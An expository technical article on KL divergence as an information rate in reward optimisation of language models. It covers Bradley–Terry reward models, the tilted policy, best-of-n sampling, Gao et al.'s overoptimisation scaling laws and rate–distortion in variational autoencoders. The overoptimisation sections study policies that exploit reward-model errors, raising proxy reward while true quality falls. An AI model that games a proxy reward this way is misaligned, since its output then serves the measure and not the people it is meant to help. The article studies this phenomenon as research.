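# KL divergence as an information rate: the rate–distortion view of reward optimisation

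## Reward models, reference policies and KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers who tune a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality use it to track how far the model has moved from its starting point. Researchers who train variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, treat KL divergence as an information rate, meaning the amount of information the compressed code carries about its source. They balance this rate against reconstruction error. In the rate–distortion view of reward optimisation, a language model's distance from its starting point is likewise an amount of information, used to increase reward.

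### Learning a reward from comparisons

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for producing outputs is called a policy. The model before reward optimisation is the reference policy, π₀, and the model afterwards is the tuned policy, π.

The qualities developers want from tuning, such as helpful answers and faithful summaries, are hard to write down as a formula and hard to score by hand. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. People are better at saying which of several responses is best, so developers usually start by having labellers compare responses to the same prompt, then fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is typically a language model whose last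 layer outputs a single number, r(x, y).

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of one point in reward therefore predicts that labellers choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labelled pairs.

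Only differences in reward enter this loss, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted their scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero, while Ziegler's team rescaled theirs to mean zero and variance one. A "unit of reward" may therefore differ between papers.

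Reinforcement learning then trains the language model while the reward model stays fixed. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards responses that score well. After this training, labellers preferred the outputs of Ouyang's model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Training raises a proxy reward, which differs from the gold reward, the score that stands for what people actually want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference to the reward model's limited capacity and to its training on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of responses. In Ouyang's experiments, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, close to the roughly 73% rate at which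 labellers agreed with one another. But some errors are clearly not human noise. Stiennon's larger reward model scored the title of a post above the same title printed twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

Errors like these matter more once optimisation begins, because training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting overoptimisation, in which further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward.

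### Measuring distance from the reference policy

One reason to keep the tuned policy near π₀ is that the reward model was trained on responses like those π₀ produces, so its scores are less trustworthy on other responses. Another is to preserve variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, with no restraint, the best policy for a given prompt puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. The usual restraint is KL divergence, which Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations still used as of 2026.

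For a single prompt the definition is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

with the sum running over all responses y. The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Tuning changes these to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Response A contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139 to the KL divergence of the tuned policy from the reference, B contributes −0.081, C contributes nothing, and D contributes 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.555. The total is 0.335 nats. The total is never negative, even though individual terms can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

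KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not strictly a distance. Swapping them in the example changes the value to 0.260. The order used here averages over the tuned policy's responses, so the divergence is large when the tuned policy often produces responses that π₀ almost never would.

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), so there are too many possible responses to sum over. Developers instead estimate the divergence by sampling responses from π, subtracting each response's log probability under the reference policy from its log probability under π, and averaging the differences. The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so 10 nats over a 200-token response averages 0.05 nats per token. On geometric average, each token is then about 5% more likely under the tuned policy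 than under the reference policy, and the whole response is about 22,000 times more likely.

The KL figures quoted for a training run are per response, averaged over prompts. A reported 10 nats can mean 2 on some prompts and 30 on others. KL also depends on response length, and theorists sometimes let the KL limit grow with it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for instance, sets a limit proportional to the number of tokens.

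### A price or a budget

There are two ways to write the problem of raising reward while staying close to π₀. The penalty form charges for distance:

maximise E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the expected proxy reward under π and λ is the KL price, in units of reward per nat. The budget form sets a ceiling:

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K,

where K is the KL budget, the largest average KL allowed per response.

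One family of policies solves both. The tilted policy reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward,

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that it solves the penalty form, take logarithms of this definition, solve for r, and substitute. For any policy π at all, the objective on a given prompt becomes

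E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π₀) = λ ln Z(x) − λ · KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π is the tilted policy π_λ, so π_λ maximises the penalty form. A policy with more reward than π_λ and no more KL would score higher on the penalty form, so none exists. This means π_λ also solves the budget form when the budget equals its own KL. Lowering λ until the KL of π_λ reaches K gives the solution for a budget of K.

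*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that this solution is unique. It also shows that a policy within the KL budget whose reward is ε below the best achievable is at most ε/λ nats from the tilted policy. Near-optimal policies are therefore all close to the tilted policy, unless λ is tiny.

Now give responses A to D in the small example rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The tuned distribution chosen above earned an average reward of 1.80 for its 0.335 nats. A tilted policy with λ of about 1.29 spends the same KL and earns 1.86. Other prices give other tilted policies:

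| KL price λ | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.29, 0.24 | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.17, 0.31, 0.43 | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.20, 0.75 | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| towards 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

The first 0.14 nats of KL raise expected reward by 0.55, and the last 0.90 raise it by only 0.31. Plotted as expected reward against KL, these policies lie on a curve that rises ever more slowly. This curve is the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward attainable at each level of KL. Its slope is the KL coefficient λ. To show this, let t = 1/λ and ψ(t) = ln Z. Differentiating ψ gives the tilted policy's expected reward, ψ′(t), and the definition of KL then gives its KL as tψ′(t) − ψ(t). As t increases, reward rises at the rate ψ″(t) and KL at the rate tψ″(t), so the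 slope is their ratio, 1/t = λ. At λ = 1, for example, another 0.01 nats of KL raises expected reward by about 0.01.

The same holds across many prompts if the limit is on their average KL, as in Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024). The same trade-off rate between reward and KL then applies to every prompt, and more of the KL goes to prompts where responses differ widely in reward. Yang's team limits the KL for each prompt separately, which in effect gives each prompt its own trade-off rate.

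In theory, setting the KL coefficient λ is equivalent to setting a KL budget. The two are less interchangeable in a training run, because training does not reach the exact optimum and nobody knows the frontier beforehand. Three of Stiennon's runs against one reward model used coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 and ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Two more runs at 0.05, against other reward models, ended at 18.0 and 14.0 nats. Ziegler's team found that even a change of random seed could leave runs with the same coefficient at quite different KL, and for some experiments it adjusted the coefficient during training to hold KL at a chosen target. Doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the tilted policy unchanged, so comparing λ between papers is of little use unless their reward scales match.

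### Best-of-n

There is a way to optimise a proxy reward that needs no training at all. Best-of-n draws n responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure as a whole is a policy, since it too gives each response some probability, and so it has a KL from π₀. The usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from π₀ by replacing each response's score with its rank among all the responses π₀ might give, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank u of a single draw is uniformly distributed, and the rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under the second distribution, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because KL grows with the logarithm of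 n, reaching a large KL takes many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a figure of around 60,000 for 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The best-of-n policy can never be more than ln 2 (0.69 nats) from the reference policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overestimates the KL because its derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, whereas a model with few responses will draw the same one repeatedly. In the four-response example, best-of-4 has a true KL of 0.59 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. Its reward is 2.08, compared with 2.13 for the tilted policy with the same KL. For long responses the correction hardly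 matters. By the paper's bound, if no response has a probability above one in a billion and no two tie in score, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000.

Best-of-n is similar to drawing from π₀ until a response lands in a chosen set. If a single draw lands there with probability p, the resulting policy has a KL of −ln p from π₀, as OpenAI notes. The quantity −ln p also has a meaning outside machine learning, as the standard measure of how much information someone gains on learning that a draw fell in the set. Accepting only response D in the example gives a KL of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the last entry in the table. Accepting only the top 1/n of responses gives a KL of ln n, which exceeds that of best-of-n by less than one nat.

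That is suggestive, but it covers only one special kind of policy and doesn't cover reward. Korbak and his co-authors offer a broader interpretation, in which π₀ is a prior belief, the exponentiated reward is evidence, and the tilted policy is the updated belief. They concede that this doesn't explain why expected reward rose roughly with the square root of KL in published training runs. Is the KL divergence of the tuned policy from π₀ an amount of information in the coding-theory sense, and if so, does that explain how reward changes with it?

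## What the overoptimisation experiments measured

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported the square-root pattern after training assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against learned reward models. When they plotted each assistant's proxy reward against the square root of its KL from the reference policy, the points lay close to a straight line. Assistants of different sizes trained against the same reward model gave roughly parallel lines. The KL penalty can't have had much effect on this pattern, because its coefficient was 0.001 and KL mostly stayed below 100 nats, which kept the penalty below 0.1 points of reward. As one of their "bolder guesses", the team suggested that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at each KL.

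The proxy reward can rise in a straight line even if the assistants aren't getting better. To check whether they were, Bai's team split its comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised assistants against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model that wasn't used for training gave lower scores. The team acknowledged that this check is weak, because two reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Human labels would show whether the assistants had improved, but plotting true quality against KL requires a great many of them.

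### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a reward model instead of the labellers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang's work and treated its score as the gold reward. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already tuned on human-written demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model then labelled each pair, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The team held back 10,000 for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

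They then optimised the policy against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. They set the penalty on KL from the reference policy to zero in all but one set of PPO runs. The gold model scored the responses throughout but had no influence on training. They shifted the gold model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a variance of one.

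As the policy moved away from the reference, the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

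### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold reward R as a function of the root-KL distance d, the square root of KL(π‖π₀). For best-of-n they used

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. In terms of the KL itself, K = d², the best-of-n formula is α√K − βK. The gold reward is a square-root gain minus a flat charge of β for every nat.

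Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak, and setting R to zero gives the distance at which further optimisation has cancelled all the earlier gains.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
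|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(The paper's caption for its plot of the highest best-of-n scores gives α/2β, but that is the distance at the peak and not the score there.)

The best-of-n curve falls back to zero gain at twice its peak distance, or four times its peak KL. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually, reaching zero gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times its peak KL.

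The formulas also differ in how sensitive the peak is to errors in the coefficients. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 150. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak to 4.9 nats. For reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.4 put the peak at 20 nats, and the same 10% reduction in β moves it to 35, because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on α/β.

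### How well the formulas predicted

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction made in advance. Gao's team chose the formula with data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The gold rewards followed the extrapolated curves well. The extension took 60 times as many samples, but the formula depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

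For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of the data and compared the extrapolation with the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already tried several formulas and rejected some for extrapolating badly.

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy and only β varied. Under both methods, β shrank as proxies grew. Because α is constant for reinforcement learning, this means the gold reward peaks higher and at a larger KL with a larger proxy, as long as the peak lies beyond one nat. The team could use these trends to predict the best attainable gold reward from the size of the proxy. More comparison data also raised the gold reward, but the coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend with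 dataset size.

Policy size mattered less than the team had expected. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This result is only suggestive, because two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

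### What the coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two ways a proxy can fail. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy reward then partly selects for favourable noise. On average, each extra point of proxy reward brings a fraction of a point of gold reward, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Under these assumptions, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. They therefore use the difference between α and the slope of the proxy curve to measure how much of the optimisation selects for noise.

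The downturn must have another cause. Gao et al. expect it to be mostly that optimisation reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. On this interpretation, β measures how fragile the proxy is, and its fall with proxy size means that larger proxies are more robust.

This reading is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. They vary the size of the proxy, the data and the policy, and none of these variations separates the effect of noise from that of unfamiliar responses. The interpretation of α also assumes that the proxy reward is linear in d, which turned out to be only roughly true.

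### Weak points in the fits

Gao's team chose d as the coordinate at the outset, citing Bai's observation that KL behaves like a squared distance when the policy has changed only a little. Every formula listed in the paper begins with a factor of d, so the good fits show that a square-root rise is compatible with the data, but they don't measure the exponent. The curves give some support to a theory that predicts a square root, but less than an experiment would if it fitted the power of KL as a free parameter and found one half.

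The reinforcement learning formula also fails near the reference policy. Its slope, the gold reward gained per unit of distance, is α − β ln d − β, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. According to the paper, the formula probably doesn't hold there. Because every proxy has the same α, all the curves meet at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. At shorter distances, the formula predicts more gold reward for proxies with a larger β. These are the smaller, worse proxies, and there is no obvious reason why they should do better over the first nat.

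*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also tested two alternatives to the logarithmic curve that have a finite slope at the origin. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) gave a curve that extrapolated much worse. The power law d(α − βd^γ) needs a third coefficient, and its best fits had a small γ, which makes it nearly the same as the logarithmic curve over the range of the data. The logarithm may therefore be only a convenient description of a slowly bending curve at moderate and large KL.

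Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy reward satisfactorily. This is the most awkward gap for the rate–distortion view, because the proxy reward is the one that the reward–KL frontier describes. For best-of-n, a straight line in d looked right, but the points curved slightly and the line fitted badly. The formulas used for the gold reward gave extrapolations that were too low at high KL. After a bend at low KL, the proxy rewards did seem to approach a straight line in d, as in Bai's runs. The simple formulas therefore describe the gold reward, which the policy never optimised directly, but a theory of the frontier has to be tested against the proxy reward.

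The setup has other limits. Nearly all the runs used one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, although the team saw similar-looking curves in a question-answering task. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may share errors that people would not make. Since the gold model is right by definition, the experiments leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

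In the one set of runs with a KL penalty, the penalty raised the proxy reward available at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold reward there. It acted like stopping the run early. This result could be especially sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL figure from one method can't be applied to the other.

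### Later experiments

Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than it supports either formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing formulas against each other. Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven strengths of KL restraint. They replaced the gold reward with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

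Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms. Gao's logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape Gao had used for best-of-n, did about as well as the logarithmic formula. The results favour d over KL as the coordinate, at least among these curves, but don't show which of the two formulas in d is better. Neither can be right far beyond the peak, because both fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

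Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against an estimate of KL in the opposite order, KL(π₀‖π), which averages over the reference policy's responses. They again found a hump and fitted it with the same formula. If the hump appears with either order, its shape alone is poor evidence that KL(π‖π₀) is special as a measure of information.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, returned to PPO with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies and policies. They repeated the cycle four times, collecting new comparisons and training a new proxy each time. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, although some overoptimisation remained.

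Gao's team had made a prediction about such cycles. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round covering the whole distance. With the illustrative values used above, four rounds would add 2.5 to a peak of 1.8. Wolf's most successful recipe doesn't fit the assumptions behind this sum. It restarted from the reference policy in every round, so distance did not accumulate, and it pooled all the comparisons collected so far, so the proxies improved. Continuing from the previous round's policy is nearer to what Gao's team had in mind, and it did badly, because policies that had overoptimised did not recover. But each of those rounds ran for 6,000 steps, whereas the predicted gain comes from keeping every round short. The formula for repeated rounds therefore remains largely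 untested by these runs.

Two studies from autumn 2026 update the experiments with newer models, but neither settles the choice of formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. It took the square-root rise with KL as its starting point and fitted the highest gold reward each proxy reached against the number of comparisons used to train that proxy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing models with a version of DPO in which a language-model judge compares fresh responses throughout training. One 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold Elo rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. The paper does not draw a quantitative frontier from its KL figures,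 because earlier processing had smoothed some and the records for others were incomplete.

Raychev and colleagues also found that, with judges trained to reason before answering, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320. Gao found that policy size hardly moves the peak, but measured the peak's position in nats rather than training steps, so the two results may be compatible despite seeming to conflict.

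Gao's result on the KL penalty also has some support. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with no KL penalty and with four penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Overoptimisation was similar at every setting, as measured by a separate gold judge.

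## Rate and distortion in variational autoencoders

Gao and colleagues plotted reward against a distance derived from KL, but their experiments did not depend on interpreting KL as a measure of information. Researchers have developed that interpretation most fully for variational autoencoders, using the theory of lossy compression that Claude Shannon founded.

### Shannon's rate–distortion function

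A lossy code replaces each data item x, such as a number or an image, with a reconstruction y that may differ from it. (In this setting x is no longer a prompt, y is no longer a response, and R stands for rate, not gold reward.) The distortion is the average error, for instance the average squared difference between x and y. The rate is the mutual information between them,

I(X; Y) = average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)),

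where p(y|x) is the distribution of reconstructions for one item and p(y) is their distribution over all the data. If every item has the same distribution of reconstructions, y reveals nothing about x and the mutual information is zero.

The rate–distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information any code can have while keeping the average distortion at or below D. Cover and Thomas (1991) prove in *Elements of Information Theory* that R(D) is also the fewest bits per item that a decoder needs to rebuild a long sequence of independent items with average distortion at most D.

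Only a few sources have a simple formula for R(D). For a normally distributed number with variance σ², and squared error as the distortion, it is

R(D) = ½ ln(σ²/D)

when D is at most σ². Beyond that the rate is zero, because guessing the mean every time already achieves an error of σ².

The formula compares the uncertainty about x before and after decoding. Before decoding, x is normal with variance σ², so its entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²). After decoding, the remaining error has a mean square of at most D. The normal distribution has the most entropy for a given mean square, so the error's entropy is at most ½ ln(2πeD). The code must therefore supply at least the difference, ½ ln(σ²/D). A code supplies exactly this amount if its errors are normal with variance D and independent of the reconstruction.

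Cutting the error to a quarter of the variance takes ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats, or one bit. Each further bit divides the error by four, so it reduces the error by less than the bit before. The limit applies to long sequences. With one bit for a single number, the best option is to record whether it is above or below the mean, which leaves an error of 0.36σ² instead of 0.25σ².

### Encoder, decoder and prior

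A variational autoencoder (VAE) has three parts. The encoder q(z|x) turns an item x into a distribution over codes z, usually short lists of numbers. The decoder p(x|z) turns a code back into a distribution over items. The prior m(z) is a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on any item, typically a standard normal. To generate a new item, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability the model gives to the data. That means averaging the decoder's output over every possible code, which is too expensive. Developers instead maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which for one item is

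E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ m(z)),

with the expectation over codes from the encoder. The ELBO never exceeds ln p(x), the log probability the model gives to x. It falls short by the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the exact distribution over codes that the prior and decoder imply for x.

Averaged over the data, the two terms become a distortion and a rate:

D = −E[ln p(x|z)], R = average over x of KL(q(z|x) ‖ m(z)), ELBO = −(D + R).

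The distortion is high when the decoder gives the original item a low probability. If the decoder is normal with a fixed variance v, the distortion is the squared error divided by 2v, plus a constant. The rate is the extra code length needed to describe the encoder's codes with a coding scheme designed for the prior.

For normally distributed data, this rate can equal Shannon's. Let x be normal with mean zero and variance one, and let the encoder output z = ax plus independent normal noise of variance s², with a² + s² = 1. Averaged over the data, z then has the same standard normal distribution as the prior. The best reconstruction of x is az, which has a mean squared error of s². The average KL between encoder and prior is ½(a² + s² − 1 − ln s²) = ½ ln(1/s²), which is the rate–distortion function at D = s². For example, when s² = 0.25, the VAE has a rate of 0.69 nats and an error of 0.25.

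Most VAEs only approximate Shannon's rate–distortion curve. In *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that restricting reconstructions to what a given decoder can produce can only raise the rate needed at each distortion, so a VAE gives an upper bound on the curve. They also trained a VAE on a five-dimensional normal source, for which the curve is known, and its results stayed close to the curve at every rate they tried. A normal source is a favourable case, though, because the best code belongs to the family of distributions the VAE uses.

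### How much of the rate is information

The KL in a VAE's rate compares the encoder with a prior that the developer chose, whereas the KL in mutual information compares it with the average code distribution q(z), which comes from encoding the whole dataset. The two are related through

ln[q(z|x)/m(z)] = ln[q(z|x)/q(z)] + ln[q(z)/m(z)].

Averaging both sides over items and their codes gives

R = I(X; Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ m(z)).

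The rate is the mutual information between items and codes, plus the mismatch between the average code distribution and the prior. Doubling every code in the normal example raises the rate without adding information about x. The decoder can halve the codes again, so the information stays at 0.69 nats and the error at 0.25. But the codes now have variance 4 while the prior still has variance 1, and this mismatch adds 0.81 nats, bringing the rate to 1.50 nats.

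Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, derived this decomposition and measured both parts for VAEs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Numbers per code | Rate (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Mismatch with prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.20 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

The mutual information here measures how much information a code carries about which of the 60,000 training images produced it, so it can't exceed ln 60,000, or 11.0 nats. The longer codes nearly reach that limit. Lengthening the code from 10 to 20 numbers raised the rate by a nat without adding any information. A high rate can therefore come from an informative code, a badly fitting prior or both.

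### The rate–distortion plane

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, combined the upper bound on information with a lower one from the decoder. Let H be the entropy of the data, which is a property of the dataset and not of the model. Behind each code z lies a true distribution q(x|z) of the items that could have produced it, and the decoder p(x|z) approximates that distribution. The distortion is then

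D = H − I(X; Z) + average over z of KL(q(x|z) ‖ p(x|z)).

The last term is never negative, and neither is the mismatch in the rate, so

H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R.

Adding the expressions for D and R cancels the mutual information:

D + R = H + decoder error + prior mismatch.

The negative ELBO is thus the entropy of the data plus two modelling errors. How much information the code carries doesn't enter the total.

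Each model is a point on a plane, with its rate on the horizontal axis and its distortion on the vertical. No model can lie below the line D + R = H. For discrete data neither coordinate can be negative, so the feasible region is everything on or above that line in the positive quadrant. At one end of the line, where R = H and D = 0, the code holds everything the decoder needs to reproduce each item perfectly. Alemi and colleagues call this the auto-encoding limit. The other end, where R = 0 and D = H, is the auto-decoding limit. There the code holds no information about the item, and the decoder models the whole data distribution by itself. A worse prior moves a model to the right, and a worse decoder moves it up.

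Real networks can't reach the whole line. The best points they can reach form a frontier above it, and developers move along this frontier with the β-VAE, a variant that minimises

D + wR,

where w is the β-VAE weight. (Papers write it as β, a letter already in use for a coefficient of the overoptimisation curves.) The KL penalty in reward optimisation can also be read as the rate term of such an objective. Models with the same value of D + wR lie on a straight line of slope −w. The best model is where the lowest such line touches the frontier, so the frontier's slope there is −w. A small weight makes rate cheap and gives a detailed code. A large weight gives a sparse one, and w = 1 recovers the ordinary ELBO. Some authors, including Wu and colleagues, put the weight on distortion instead, which reverses the meaning of large and small values.

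### A tie along the frontier

A slope identifies a single point on the frontier only where the frontier is curved. With unlimited flexibility in the encoder, decoder and prior, the frontier is the straight line D = H − R. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so every point on it has the same ELBO.

Suppose each data item is a pair of fair coin flips, so H is 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. One model stores both flips in the code, with a rate of 1.39 nats and no distortion. Another stores only the first flip and has the decoder treat the second as a fair coin, so its rate and distortion are both 0.69 nats. A third stores nothing, so its rate is zero and its distortion is 1.39 nats. All three match the data distribution exactly and score −1.39, though their codes store different amounts of information.

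No choice of the β-VAE weight w singles out an intermediate point on the line D = H − R. On this line, D + wR equals H − (1 − w)R, which is the same at every point when w = 1. The minimum is at the auto-encoding limit for any weight below one and at the auto-decoding limit for any weight above one.

Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with a known answer. Each item began as a hidden binary variable that took one value 70% of the time. They added normal noise that depended on the variable, then sorted the result into 30 bins. They chose the noise so that the bin carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable. The model had 30 possible codes and was flexible enough to reach either limit.

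Training on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but the rate was only 0.0002 nats, so the code was useless. The same model matched the data equally well when trained to minimise D + |0.5 − R|, which penalises any departure from a target rate of 0.5 nats. It reached a rate of 0.4999 nats and recovered two clusters of codes holding about 70% and 30% of the probability. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results.

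This is good evidence that the ELBO doesn't determine the code. It is weaker evidence that target rates solve the problem, because the target came from the process that generated the data, and nobody has that number for real data. The penalty also doesn't favour the target over higher rates, because along the ideal line each nat of rate above the target lowers D by one nat and raises the penalty by one nat. Multiplying the penalty by any factor greater than one would make the target the unique minimum.

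On MNIST, the same team trained 12 architectures at weights from 0.1 to 10, for 209 runs in all. One architecture, with a simple encoder and a powerful decoder that predicts pixels one after another, covered the whole range of behaviour:

| β-VAE weight | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Sum | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly identical to the input |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit in the same style |
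| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit, with details that vary |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |

The last two models differ by 0.3 nats in ELBO, but one preserves the digit's identity while the other turned an 8 into a 3. Alemi's team therefore recommends reporting rate and distortion separately, rather than only their sum or a log likelihood.

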